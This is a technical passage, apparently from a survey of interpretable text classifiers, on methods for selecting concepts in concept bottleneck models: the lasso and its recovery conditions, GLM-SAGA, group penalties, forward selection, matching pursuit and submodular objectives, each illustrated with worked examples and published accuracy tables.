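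### When the lasso finds the right set

Statisticians have worked out when the lasso can recover a true set of concepts. Suppose the label depends on the concepts in a set $T$, plus noise, and on nothing else in the pool. Let $R_{TT}$ be the matrix of correlations within $T$, let $R_{jT}$ be the row of correlations between an outside concept $j$ and the members of $T$, and let $\mathrm{sign}(w_T)$ be the column of signs of the true weights. The irrepresentable condition requires that

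$$\big|R_{jT}\,R_{TT}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_T)\big| < 1$$

for every concept $j$ outside $T$. If this holds with some margin, and the true weights are not too small, then with enough texts and a suitable $\lambda$ the lasso selects exactly $T$ with high probability. If the left side is greater than 1 for some concept, no choice of $\lambda$ makes the selection reliable, however many texts there are.

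The condition limits how closely the members of $T$ can jointly approximate a concept outside $T$. When the members are uncorrelated and all have positive weights, the left side is the absolute value of the sum of the outside concept's correlations with them. In that case, an outside concept that has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two members breaks the condition.

Concept D from the previous section, "would recommend the place", shows what happens then. Its score is the sum of the standardized scores of A, B and C. Suppose the rating depends only on A, B and C, and the pool consists of these three and D. The left side for D is 1.68. The lasso starts with D, which has a correlation of 0.78 with the rating, then adds A at $\lambda = 0.308$ and B at 0.129. C never enters, even as $\lambda$ goes to zero. D, A and B together predict the rating exactly as well as A, B and C do, because C's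 score is a combination of the other three. But the explanation leaves out C, "good value", and includes a vague summary instead.

For a near-duplicate, the left side is close to 1. If $T$ is A, B and C, it is 0.909 for A′, so the condition holds with a margin of only 0.091. A′ also carries a little information of its own. Its $c_j$ after a least-squares fit on A and B was 0.036, and dividing this by the margin gives $0.0356/0.0909 = 0.391$, the $\lambda$ at which A′ entered. Dividing by this margin multiplies $c_j$ by eleven, even when $c_j$ comes only from chance correlations. With 1,000 texts, an A′ with no information of its own would typically still have a $c_j$ of about 0.008 by chance, and if the sign were positive it would enter at around $\lambda = 0.09$.

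An exact duplicate has a value of 1, which violates the condition. The lasso can't distinguish the two columns, because any split of the weight between them gives the same predictions and the same penalty.

Language models propose both kinds of troublesome concept. They suggest several ways to praise the food, each with a value near 1, and general phrases such as "a great evening out", which overlap with the food, the staff and the price and can easily have values above 1. Even when all concepts overlap, the value stays below 1 if every pair, inside and outside $T$, has the same positive correlation below 1 and all true weights are positive. The adaptive lasso doesn't need the condition in theory, but it needs enough texts to estimate the initial weights accurately.

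### Fitting the whole path with GLM-SAGA

Concept bottleneck models for images and text have largely taken their fitting procedure from Wong and colleagues, who wanted to make the last layer of a trained network small enough for people to inspect. Their solver, GLM-SAGA, fits an elastic net for a series of penalties. It begins with the smallest penalty at which every weight is zero, which for standardized scores and a centered label is

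$$\lambda_{\max} = \max_j \frac{1}{n\alpha} \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij}\,y_i\Big|.$$

The procedure then lowers the penalty in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, down to a thousandth of $\lambda_{\max}$. Wong and colleagues use 100 penalties and start each fit from the previous solution, so each fit usually needs little further optimization.

Within each fit, the solver repeats two operations. First, it moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on a small batch of examples, corrected with stored gradients to reduce noise. Then, for a step size $\gamma$, it moves every weight toward zero by $\gamma\lambda\alpha$, sets any weight that would cross zero to exactly zero, and divides the rest by $1 + \gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)$. Without this second operation, an ordinary gradient method tends to leave tiny non-zero weights.

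For a linear layer, a text's gradient is its prediction error times its concept scores, so the solver needs to store only the error for each class instead of the full gradient. For DBpedia, with 560,000 texts and fourteen classes, that is 7.8 million numbers, compared with 3.7 billion for full gradients over 476 concepts.

On 50,000 images with 2,048 features, GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes on a GPU, while glmnet, a standard CPU solver, took almost 13 hours. Both used $\alpha = 0.99$, which keeps the fit close to a lasso while the small squared term makes the solution unique. With only 1,000 images, glmnet was faster, taking two minutes while GLM-SAGA took nine. Someone who pays for a language model to score a sample of 1,000 texts therefore doesn't need GLM-SAGA.

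With the same settings, the path for the restaurant example covers different budgets unevenly. Of the 100 fits, which start at $\lambda_{\max} = 0.606$, one has no concepts, two have only A, three have A and B, four have A, A′ and B, and the remaining 90 have all four. In a larger pool, several concepts can enter between two neighboring penalties, so the path may skip the desired budget. Using more closely spaced penalties in that range usually fixes this.

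The user still has to choose one model from the path. Wong and colleagues hold out a tenth of the training data and choose the sparsest model whose accuracy on that data is at most 5% below the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative. With a fixed budget of *k* concepts, the user would instead choose the most accurate model that uses at most *k*.

### Many classes, and penalties on whole concepts

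With several classes, each concept has one weight per class, and the L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of all these weights. A concept stays in the model if its weight is non-zero for any class, so a weight matrix that is almost all zeros can still keep most of the pool. If each class independently had non-zero weights for 5% of the concepts, about 51% of the pool would remain with fourteen classes and 99% with a hundred.

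Real classes don't choose concepts independently, but pools written by language models may be no better in this respect. The 476 DBpedia concepts come from separate prompts for each class, 34 per class. If each class kept five of its own, 99% of the weights would be zero, but anyone checking the whole model would still have to read 70 concepts. (The number of effective concepts, a measure that comes up later, counts concepts per class, so it would reflect the five and not the 70.) The image results of Wong and colleagues show the same pattern on a larger scale. Their ImageNet model uses about 20 of 2,048 features for each of a thousand classes, which makes about 20,000 non-zero weights, or about ten per feature.

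A group penalty treats all of a concept's weights as one unit. If $W_{jm}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $m$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\sum_m W_{jm}^2}.$$

By the earlier argument, all of concept $j$'s weights are zero if $\sqrt{\sum_m c_{jm}^2} \le \lambda$, where $c_{jm}$ measures how the concept's scores correlate with the errors for class $m$. A concept that helps predict several classes a little can therefore be kept even if no single $|c_{jm}|$ exceeds $\lambda$.

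One concept with a weight of 0.3 for each of four classes has an L1 penalty of 1.2, and so do four concepts that each have a weight of 0.3 for one class. The group penalty is 0.6 for the shared concept and 1.2 for the four separate ones, so it favors using fewer concepts in the whole model. However, a concept that remains under the group penalty normally has a non-zero weight for every class, so a model with 30 concepts gives each class an explanation of up to 30 lines. Using both penalties can reduce the number of concepts in the whole model and in each class's explanation, but adds a second setting to tune.

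The group penalty doesn't stop the fit from selecting near-duplicates. With a single output, the inner square root is $|w_j|$, so the group penalty reduces to the lasso and gives the same selection from A, A′, B and C.

### Brain responses from 29 questions

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) use a group penalty to shorten a list of yes/no questions about text. Their method, QA-Emb, represents a passage by a language model's answers to questions such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" They prompted GPT-4 for questions that might predict brain activity and got 674. They then tried to predict the fMRI responses of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of stories.

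Benara and colleagues compress each person's responses, which cover about 100,000 small brain regions, into 100 numbers per time point. An L1 penalty could keep different questions for each of these 100 outputs and so discard hardly any overall. They instead use a multi-task elastic net (scikit-learn's *MultiTaskElasticNet*), which adds a squared term to the group penalty and keeps a question only if it is useful across the outputs. They try 20 penalty strengths, then refit the model on the selected questions with a ridge penalty, which undoes much of the shrinkage.

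For one of the three people, 29 questions gave an average correlation of 0.122 between predicted and actual brain responses to new stories. An older interpretable method with 985 features reached 0.118. QA-Emb reached 0.136 for the same person in a comparison without the limit of 29, so removing 96% of the questions lowered the correlation by about a tenth. These figures measure correlation with noisy brain recordings, not classification accuracy, but they come from text and a pool of questions that a language model wrote.

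The elastic net, which Benara and colleagues describe as a way to remove redundant and uninformative questions, is better suited to removing uninformative ones. By default, scikit-learn gives the group term and the squared term equal shares ($\alpha = 0.5$). At that value, A′ entered the restaurant model before B.

### Accuracy of sparse text classifiers

Sun and colleagues train the final layer of their text classifiers with an elastic net at $\alpha = 0.99$ and a single penalty of $\lambda = 0.0007$. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), an earlier version of the work, compares the sparse layer with an unpenalized one on the same four pools, using the language model RoBERTa, with and without a correction to the concept scores.

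| Dataset | Pool | No penalty | With penalty | Corrected scores, no penalty | Corrected scores, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 208 | 91.4% | 90.9% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.6% | 93.3% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| AG News | 216 | 89.9% | 89.7% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| DBpedia | 476 | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The penalty lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point in every comparison. On DBpedia without the correction, however, that small drop increases the number of errors by half, adding about 600 on 70,000 test texts. These comparisons don't count the concepts that remain, so they don't show how much the penalty shortens the list.

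The penalty may not remove many concepts on the film reviews. A standardized concept unrelated to the label has, by chance, a $c_j$ of about the typical prediction error divided by $\sqrt n$. With 6,920 training texts and a typical error of 0.2, this is 0.0024, more than three times the penalty. Many unrelated concepts would then get a small weight. The same penalty excludes such concepts far more easily on the two datasets with 560,000 texts.

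The right-hand columns also need caution. The correction sets a concept's training score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different class from the one the concept was written for. A positive film review gets zero for every negative concept, even if it criticizes the plot. The concept layer trained on these scores therefore learns the label along with the concepts. This is a form of leakage, because the scores contain label information that isn't part of the concepts' stated meaning. Leakage would also make the concepts written for one class more interchangeable, so the penalty could delete many of them without worsening the fit. The names of the remaining concepts would then be less useful for explaining why the model made a prediction.

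Wong and colleagues tested a simpler method, which is to fit without a penalty and read only the largest weights. They used BERT, a language model whose last layer supplies hundreds of unnamed features. The test sets for comments contain equal numbers of both classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Text task | Unpenalized, all weights | Unpenalized, top five | Sparse, all weights | Sparse, top five |
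|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Obscene comments | 80.4% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| Insults | 72.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

The five largest weights of an unpenalized model are nearly useless by themselves, because the rest of the weight is spread thinly over many overlapping features. In the sparse models, five features keep most of the accuracy. For insults, the sparse model is better than the full one, perhaps because it overfits less. The results are worse for a second BERT model, trained to rely less on mentions of identity groups, where the sparse layer lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 87.6% on toxic comments and from 77.5% to 69.0% on threats.

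Sparsity also helped people predict what a model would do, though Wong and colleagues tested this only on images. They showed participants five features and their weights for an unnamed class, then asked which of three images the model would rate highest for that class. Participants were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the unpenalized one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

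### Selecting first and naming afterwards

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many clicks a headline gets. It trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings and selects the features that predict the outcome. A language model then describes each selected feature in words, which reverses the usual order of describing features before selecting them. Examples from headlines in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) include "Economic inequality" and "Cats or cat-related topics".

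*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the selection step as a statistical model, such as a lasso, that picks a fixed number of the most predictive features. With a lasso, one can reach that number by lowering $\lambda$ until enough features have entered the model. Other models can replace the lasso, and the paper uses this option to account for covariates the researcher already knows about, so that a feature that merely repeats one of them should no longer appear to be a new finding.

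Selecting features before naming them saves a lot of work, because the autoencoder supplies the feature values for every text and the language model has to describe only the selected features. But the lasso has tested the numerical features, not the phrases that describe them. De Santis and colleagues, who name autoencoder features in an image model, treat each name as a hypothesis about its feature. Before fitting the sparse layer, they have a language model label up to about 1,000 images for each concept and train new concept detectors on those labels. The corresponding step for text is to score a sample of texts on the phrases and fit the lasso again, because a phrase that describes its feature poorly may not retain the feature's predictive value.

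## Forward selection and residual matching

Forward selection adds one concept at a time, always the one with the largest marginal gain. It refits the predictor without a penalty after each addition, so it avoids the shrinkage that makes the lasso pick A′ before C. In the restaurant example it finds A, B and C, the best set of three.

### The procedure on four concepts

Forward selection needs a pool, a budget *k* and an objective such as $R^2$.

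1. Start with an empty set $T$.
2. For each concept $j$ outside $T$, fit the predictor on $T$ and $j$ together and compute the marginal gain $\Delta(j \mid T)$.
3. Add the concept with the largest gain to $T$.
4. Return to step 2, unless $T$ has $k$ concepts or the last gain was below a chosen minimum.

| Already chosen | Gain of A | Gain of A′ | Gain of B | Gain of C | Added | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
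| nothing | 0.360 | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.090 | A | 0.360 |
| A | – | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.090 | B | 0.556 |
| A, B | – | 0.007 | – | 0.090 | C | 0.646 |

A′ has the second-largest gain in round one and the smallest in round two, once A is in the set.

The procedure never reconsiders a choice, so a vague concept that enters early can distort the ones that follow. Take a pool of A, B, C and D ("would recommend the place"), where D's score is the sum of the other three. D enters first, with an $R^2$ of 0.61. "Good value" enters second and raises $R^2$ to 0.640, but its weight is −0.20, so a reader would conclude that good value lowers the rating. The weight is negative because D gives price more influence than the ratings justify.

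### Scoring candidates against the errors

Step 2 fits a separate model for every candidate. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad described in 1993, fits only one model per round. It computes the residual $y_i - \hat y_i$, the part of each rating that the chosen concepts leave unexplained, and adds the concept whose scores match the residual best:

$$\frac{\big|\sum_i s_{ij}\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\big|}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_{ij}^2}}.$$

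It then refits all the weights by least squares and computes a new residual. The refit leaves this residual uncorrelated with every chosen concept, so the procedure can't pick the same concept twice.

With standardized scores, this measure is proportional to $|c_j|$ from the lasso conditions. In the restaurant example, $|c_j|$ after selecting A is 0.04 for A′, 0.44 for B and 0.30 for C. After selecting A and B, it is 0.036 for A′ and 0.30 for C. Matching pursuit therefore also picks A, B and C.

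The two procedures don't always agree. With squared error and standardized scores and ratings, the marginal gain is

$$\Delta(j \mid T) = \frac{c_j^2}{1 - R_{j \mid T}^2},$$

where $R_{j \mid T}^2$ is the share of the variance in concept $j$'s scores that the chosen concepts account for. Matching pursuit leaves out the denominator, and so undervalues concepts that overlap with the chosen ones but still add something. Consider again the altered A′, which has a correlation of 0.9 with A and only 0.30 with the rating. After A, its $|c_j|$ is 0.24 and B's is 0.44, so matching pursuit picks B. Forward selection compares gains of 0.303 and 0.196 and picks A′. With three concepts, matching pursuit has A, B and C and an $R^2$ of 0.646, while forward selection has A, A′ and B and reaches 0.870.

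Matching pursuit's choice may still be better for a short explanation. When forward selection has selected only A and the altered A′, their weights are 1.74 and −1.26, and the negative weight makes it look as if calling a dish delicious lowers the rating.

### What each procedure costs

To choose $k$ concepts from $M$ candidates, forward selection fits $kM - k(k-1)/2$ models. For ten concepts and 1,500 candidates, that is 14,955 models. Matching pursuit fits only ten, and otherwise computes only sums of products. On 80,000 texts, one round of matching pursuit takes about 120 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second.

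For a linear predictor with squared error, forward selection can be almost as fast, because the formula above gives every gain without refitting. Logistic regression has no such exact formula. Matching pursuit is easy to adapt to logistic regression by using $y_i - p_i$ as the residual, but the score then only approximates the improvement in fit.

Refitting is worth the time when the predictor can combine concepts nonlinearly. Barlier and Skrlj use boosted decision trees, which can exploit a concept that matters only when another is present. With 32 parallel workers, one round over 1,500 candidates takes about five minutes, so choosing ten concepts takes about 50 minutes. They also repeat the selection each time the language model adds about 90 definitions to the pool. If the time is proportional to pool size, 15 repetitions take about six hours per dataset.

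Neither forward selection nor matching pursuit reduces the cost of scoring the sample. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, describe a trade-off between exploring enough concepts and controlling the cost of scoring them. For someone who pays for each language model answer, the size of the pool matters much more than the choice of procedure.

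### When to stop

A fixed budget is the simplest stopping rule. "Stop when nothing improves" doesn't work on the training data, because $R^2$ never falls when a concept joins a least-squares fit. Forward selection therefore needs a minimum gain or a separate set of texts on which to measure improvement. In the restaurant example, a minimum of 0.01 stops it after A, B and C, since A′ would add only 0.007. (The best gain among hundreds of candidates is also partly luck, a problem for the section on stability.)

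Matching pursuit can stop when either the largest $|c_j|$ or the residual is small. If every $c_j$ is exactly zero, no combination of the remaining concepts can improve a linear fit. If the values are merely small, some concepts may still improve the fit substantially together. For example, two concepts that have correlations of 0.1 and −0.1 with the rating and 0.9 with each other each have a gain of 0.01 alone, but a gain of 0.20 together. With decision trees, a pair of concepts can be useful even when each has a gain of exactly zero.

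### A concept that helps only in company

Suppose concept E, "sounds excited", has a correlation of 0.5 with the rating. Concept F, "uses many exclamation marks", has a correlation of 0, because delighted and furious reviewers use them equally often. The scorer tends to mistake exclamation marks for excitement, so E and F have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. F alone has an $R^2$ of zero and E alone has 0.25, but together they reach

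$$\frac{0.5^2}{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.391.$$

F gets a weight of −0.47, which corrects E's scores for punctuation. Statisticians call a variable like F a suppressor. The gain from adding F rises from 0 to 0.141 once E is in the set. With a submodular objective, a variable's gain can't rise as the set grows, which is why greedy selection has stronger guarantees for such objectives.

Forward selection can find the pair E and F if E enters first. If the pool also contains G, "plans to come back", which correlates at 0.55 with the rating, 0.7 with E and 0 with F, then G enters first, with an $R^2$ of 0.303. F still has a gain of zero, so E enters next and raises $R^2$ to 0.328. With a budget of two, the procedure ends there, although E and F together would reach 0.391. A minimum gain of 0.03 would stop it with G alone.

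With a budget of three, forward selection adds F last and $R^2$ reaches 0.391, but G now contributes less than 0.001. A removal step, which checks after each addition whether an earlier concept has become unnecessary, would drop G and leave the best pair. This step works only if the procedure may temporarily exceed its budget.

Still, F may not be worth including in the explanation. Readers could take its negative weight to mean that exclamation marks go with low ratings, which is false. It would be better to reword the scoring question so that E ignores punctuation than to use one of a few places for the correction.

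### Misranked pairs

So far the target has been the rating. The same greedy loop can use other targets, and the choice of target affects which concepts it tends to select.

Barlier and Skrlj choose concepts by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They start from a model that already uses ordinary table columns, such as a project's category and funding goal. A concept that only repeats what those columns contain therefore gets no credit, even if it predicts the label well by itself. Their three tasks are to predict whether a Kickstarter project succeeds, whether readers find an Amazon book review helpful, and whether a Stack Overflow question is of high quality. Each dataset has 60,000 to 80,000 texts.

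The comparison below adds ten concepts, 50 components derived from weighted word counts (TF-IDF), or 50 components of a sentence embedding. All values are AUC from five-fold cross-validation.

| Inputs to the model | Kickstarter | Amazon Books | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table columns only | 0.7444 | 0.7611 | 0.8544 |
| + word counts | 0.7528 | 0.8248 | 0.9468 |
| + embedding | 0.7572 | 0.8201 | 0.9510 |
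| + 10 concepts | 0.7639 | 0.8366 | 0.9320 |
| + 10 concepts and word counts | 0.7662 | 0.8445 | 0.9599 |
| + 10 concepts and embedding | 0.7680 | 0.8481 | 0.9612 |
| + all three | 0.7692 | 0.8510 | 0.9700 |

Ten concepts do better than either set of 50 components on two datasets and worse on Stack Overflow, where the texts are full of code and error messages. On every dataset, the word counts and the embedding improve prediction when added to the concepts, so the ten concepts miss some of the information in the text that predicts the label. The results don't show how much forward selection contributed, because Barlier and Skrlj don't try another selection rule on the same pool.

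They also use the errors to generate new concepts. They show the language model pairs that the current model ranks wrongly, such as a successful project with a predicted 35% chance of success and a failed one with 62%, and ask for a feature that separates them. They also show it correctly ranked pairs and ask it not to duplicate the signal behind those rankings. The next table compares this feedback with prompts that list only the best concepts so far and the ones already tried. Both versions ran for 15 rounds.

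| Dataset | AUC gain without error feedback | AUC gain with it | Round in which feedback reaches the other version's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 0.0212 | 0.0225 | 4 |
| Amazon Books | 0.0679 | 0.0731 | 3 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.0752 | 0.0761 | 9 |

The feedback reduces the number of rounds but has little effect on the final result. The two tables also give slightly different values for what ten concepts add, by 0.0030 on Kickstarter and 0.0015 on Stack Overflow. Both discrepancies are larger than the benefit of feedback on the same dataset. Only the difference of 0.0052 on Amazon Books is clearly larger than these discrepancies.

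The Kickstarter model also shows that a feature's importance can differ from its marginal gain. One concept, how specific the main noun in a project's title is, has an average SHAP value (its contribution to a prediction) of 2.25, compared with 0.24 for the next feature and 0.09 for the funding goal. Yet all ten concepts together raise AUC by only about 0.02. The model relies heavily on that one concept, but could probably get much of the same information from other columns without it.

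### The wording of the texts

Bravansky and colleagues select features without labels, choosing those that best help a language model predict the texts themselves. They measure this by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the actual words. For each text, they put the names of the features that are true of it into the prompt, one per line, and compute the text's perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They average perplexity over texts so that long ones don't dominate. Each round adds the feature that lowers this average most, until the set reaches a preset size or no candidate lowers the average further.

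Adding a feature to the set changes the prompt only for texts that have it, so the perplexities of the other texts can come from a cache. With 500 candidate features and 500 texts, a full round without the cache would need 250,000 perplexity calculations. If each feature is true of a tenth of the texts, caching reduces this to 25,000.

This target favors features that are common and affect many words. A feature that is true of 5% of the texts must lower their perplexity ten times as much as one that is true of 50% to have the same effect on the average. The topic of a text affects most of its nouns, so topics score well. "The reviewer changed their mind at the end" may decide a rating but affects only one sentence, so it would probably score badly. A near-duplicate of a feature already in the prompt lowers perplexity little, because the prompt already contains nearly the same information.

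Bravansky and colleagues test the method on the DBpedia and New York Times subsets described earlier and on similar subsets of Amazon reviews. They compare it with a simple baseline, in which GPT-4o reads 100 of a subset's 500 texts and writes 50 topic-related features. The labels serve only for evaluation, with three measures:

- *Class coverage* takes each class's highest correlation with any selected feature and averages over the classes.
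- *Reconstruction accuracy* is the same logistic-regression accuracy as in the clustering comparison.
- *Semantic preservation* counts the classes whose central idea appears in some feature's description, as judged by another language model.

The full method beats the baseline on all three measures and all three datasets. For class coverage and accuracy, it reaches 95% of its best performance with half as many features as the baseline needs. The baseline's prompt contains only a fifth of the texts, which may account for part of the difference. Choosing by perplexity also gives better results than sampling at random from the same deduplicated pool, which is a fairer test of the selection step. Bravansky and colleagues call this step crucial for beating the baseline.

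But the classes in all three datasets are topics or product categories, which this target favors. The results are less informative about sentiment or ratings, where reviews with opposite labels can share most of their vocabulary.

### A teacher's output

Stammer and colleagues use a form of orthogonal matching pursuit in which the target is the output of a teacher, an opaque classifier that already does the task. Let $Y_T$ contain the teacher's outputs, with a row for each text and a column for each class. A least-squares fit on the chosen concepts, with an intercept, leaves a residual matrix $R$. For a candidate with the column of scores $\mathbf{c}_j$, the matching score is

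$$\frac{\|\mathbf{c}_j^\top R\|_2}{\|\mathbf{c}_j\|_2}.$$

The numerator combines how well the candidate matches each class's residual, so a concept can score higher by helping with several classes. The intercept keeps a concept that is present almost everywhere from scoring well merely because it matches the average output.

For yes/no concepts, the denominator favors rarer ones. With a single output, if a concept is true of a share $p$ of the texts, its matching score is its correlation with the residual times $\sqrt{1-p}$, apart from a factor common to all candidates. "Mentions the food", true of 90% of reviews, keeps 32% of its correlation, while "doesn't mention the food" keeps 95%, even though the two carry identical information. Subtracting each concept's average score before dividing removes this difference.

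In each round, the method takes the texts with the largest residuals, finds the words that influence the teacher but not the current concepts, and scores only the concepts in the pool that are active on those words. Selection ends when no suitable candidate remains, when accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when progress stalls, or after a maximum number of rounds. The method then returns the set from the round with the highest validation accuracy, which may not be the last.

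On text, Stammer and colleagues use as the teacher either a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activity or a language model with a billion parameters that names the class when prompted. The tasks are to classify news articles by topic (AG News) and sentences in medical abstracts by role (PubMed). The concept pools consist of sparse autoencoder features, and all accuracies are balanced accuracies.

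| Dataset and teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Chosen concepts | Accuracy with chosen concepts | Active features in the pool | Accuracy with whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained | 90.5% | 94 | 90.4% | 31,477 | 90.4% |
| PubMed, trained | 76.1% | 100 | 76.0% | 25,893 | 73.6% |
| AG News, prompted | 69.7% | 30 | 70.5% | 9,710 | 88.3% |
| PubMed, prompted | 27.9% | 23 | 43.8% | 7,853 | 70.9% |

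About a hundred concepts are enough to match a good teacher, and on PubMed they do better than the whole pool. The concepts chosen with the prompted teacher do far worse than the pool they came from. On PubMed, that teacher is barely better than guessing among five classes. The final predictor can beat its teacher by 16 points partly because it trains on the true labels, but its concepts were still selected using a poor target.

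An experiment on six image datasets tests the parts of the method separately. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the final model and the teacher, in percentage points.

| Selection on images | Average number of concepts | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 145.0 | −0.4 |
| Without the preliminary filter on candidates | 165.7 | −0.9 |
| Residual matching over the whole pool | 190.5 | −1.3 |
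| Random choice | 231.3 | −2.1 |

On average, matching alone uses 41 fewer concepts than random choice, and restricting the candidates removes about 45 more. The results vary widely between datasets. On Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, matching alone needs 87 concepts and random choice needs 185. On a set of 102 flower species, matching alone uses more concepts than random choice (291 compared with 231). On skin lesions, even the full method uses slightly more than random choice (447 compared with 428), but its gap is 2.2 points, compared with 11.7 for random choice.

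The stopping tolerance also affects the length of the list. When Stammer and colleagues let selection on Imagenette stop 0.2 percentage points below the teacher's validation accuracy, the average set shrank from 34 concepts to 25, and test accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The same change had no effect on a dataset of dog breeds, because another stopping rule applied first.

Matching a teacher also copies its shortcuts. Suppose a teacher gives long restaurant reviews lower ratings, although length has nothing to do with the true ratings in the data. "Is a long review" would have no gain with the labels as the target, but could be one of the first concepts chosen with the teacher's output as the target. That is useful for finding out how the teacher works, but it wastes a place if the goal is to predict ratings. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that shortcuts are easier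 to spot in a small set. Using the labels as the target doesn't fully prevent the problem, because forward selection will also choose length if long reviews have lower ratings in the training data by chance.

### Image embeddings

For images, *Concepts from Representations* uses neither labels nor a teacher. It looks for concepts whose text embeddings, added together with suitable weights, best reconstruct the embeddings of the images. Let $X$ contain one image embedding per row, let $t$ be the text embedding of a candidate, and let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the concepts already chosen. With $I$ as the identity matrix, adding the candidate reduces the squared reconstruction error by

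$$\frac{\|X(I - P)\,t\|^2}{t^\top (I - P)\,t}.$$

This is forward selection's gain formula again. The numerator measures how well the candidate matches what remains of the images, and the denominator is what remains of the candidate after removing its overlap with the chosen concepts. Since $P$ is the same for every candidate, the method needs only one matrix inverse per round. (In the published algorithm, the first step maximizes the error where the objective requires minimizing it, so anyone implementing it should reverse that step.)

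The procedure stops at a preset size or when every remaining concept is an exact linear combination of the chosen ones. The second condition doesn't exclude near-duplicates, because they always have a small remainder that the chosen concepts can't reproduce. A near-duplicate can even have a large gain if the images vary a lot along its remainder.

This choice gives higher accuracy than random sampling or k-means clustering, averaged over three image datasets, especially for small sets. Accuracy is already reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly levels off at 300. But explanations of single predictions can be much longer than you would expect from these set sizes. According to the reported settings, the method describes each image using orthogonal matching pursuit with at least 650 non-zero coefficients. The examples show only the top three concepts.

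Choosing concepts by reconstruction favors whatever varies most between images, including backgrounds unrelated to the class. The method therefore has a language model rate each concept's relevance to the task from 1 to 10, and keeps only those rated above 6 before the greedy search begins. The same search could run on text embeddings, where topic and style would probably cause the same problem as backgrounds. It would need a similar filter to remove concepts that describe the texts well but are unrelated to the label.

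### A residual branch

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho et al., 2025) uses "residual" to mean part of the model, not an error. The residual branch lets information from the text's embedding reach the output without passing through the concepts. In each round, Bhan and colleagues train one model with this branch and one without it. They stop adding concepts and discard the branch when the model without it performs about as well. This test doesn't require choosing the number of concepts in advance, and it compares the concepts with the embedding's performance instead of with perfect accuracy.

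They choose concepts by a score, computed once before the rounds begin, that multiplies importance by identifiability. *Importance* measures how strongly an existing classifier's decisions depend on the direction in its embedding space that represents the concept. *Identifiability* measures how accurately a simple threshold along that direction detects the concept. An important concept that the model can't detect reliably therefore gets a low score, which neither forward selection nor matching pursuit would ensure.

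The identifiability measure also disadvantages rare concepts. The threshold is the median, so it marks half of the texts as having the concept, whatever the true share. The measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of marked texts that have the concept with the share of texts with the concept that are marked. If 10% of texts have a concept and the direction ranks them all at the top, only a fifth of the marked texts have it and F1 is 0.33. A concept that half of the texts have can reach an F1 of 1. For a task with many classes, this favors general concepts over ones specific to a single class.

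The scores stay fixed as the set grows, so they don't measure marginal gains. Bhan and colleagues limit redundancy by grouping concepts that tend to occur in the same texts. They first choose high-scoring concepts from different groups until at least 99% of the training texts contain at least one, then add one concept per group in each round. If a long wait and a packed room always occur together, the grouping keeps them from being added in the same round, but it doesn't reveal that "would recommend the place" adds nothing to the food, the staff and the price. They report that their models match the accuracy of earlier text methods with fewer concepts and detect those concepts more accurately.

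Leakage can also make the stopping test end the search too soon. The model predicts its concept scores from the same embedding that supplies the residual branch, so label information can leak into the scores. If it does, the branch becomes unnecessary even though the list still lacks concepts a reader would need. One way to check is to replace the predicted scores with yes/no answers from a separate scorer and see whether accuracy holds.

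## Submodular objectives for discrimination, coverage and diversity

Forward selection missed the pair E and F because F ("uses many exclamation marks") became useful only after E was in the set. This can't happen with a submodular objective, because no concept's marginal gain grows as the set grows. If the objective is also monotone, the same greedy loop always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. But neither $R^2$ nor accuracy is submodular, so the guarantee applies to a substitute objective, such as how well the chosen concepts represent the whole pool.

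### The two properties

Let $V$ be the candidate pool, and let $f$ give every subset of $V$ a number, with $f(\emptyset) = 0$. As before, $\Delta(j \mid T) = f(T \cup \{j\}) - f(T)$. The objective $f$ is submodular if

$$\Delta(j \mid S) \ge \Delta(j \mid T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } j \notin T,$$

and monotone if no marginal gain is negative.

The number of reviews that have at least one of the chosen concepts is both monotone and submodular. A new concept adds only the reviews that the set doesn't already reach, and a larger set never leaves more of those. If you subtract a fixed penalty for reading each concept, the result is still submodular but no longer monotone, because a concept that reaches no new reviews now lowers the total. The square of the number of concepts is monotone but not submodular, because each added concept gains more than the last (1, 3, 5 and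 so on).

A sum of individual values, such as each concept's correlation with the rating, is trivially submodular because each concept adds the same amount regardless of which others are selected. Adding two submodular objectives with non-negative weights gives another submodular objective, so discriminability and coverage can be combined in one objective.

### Facility location

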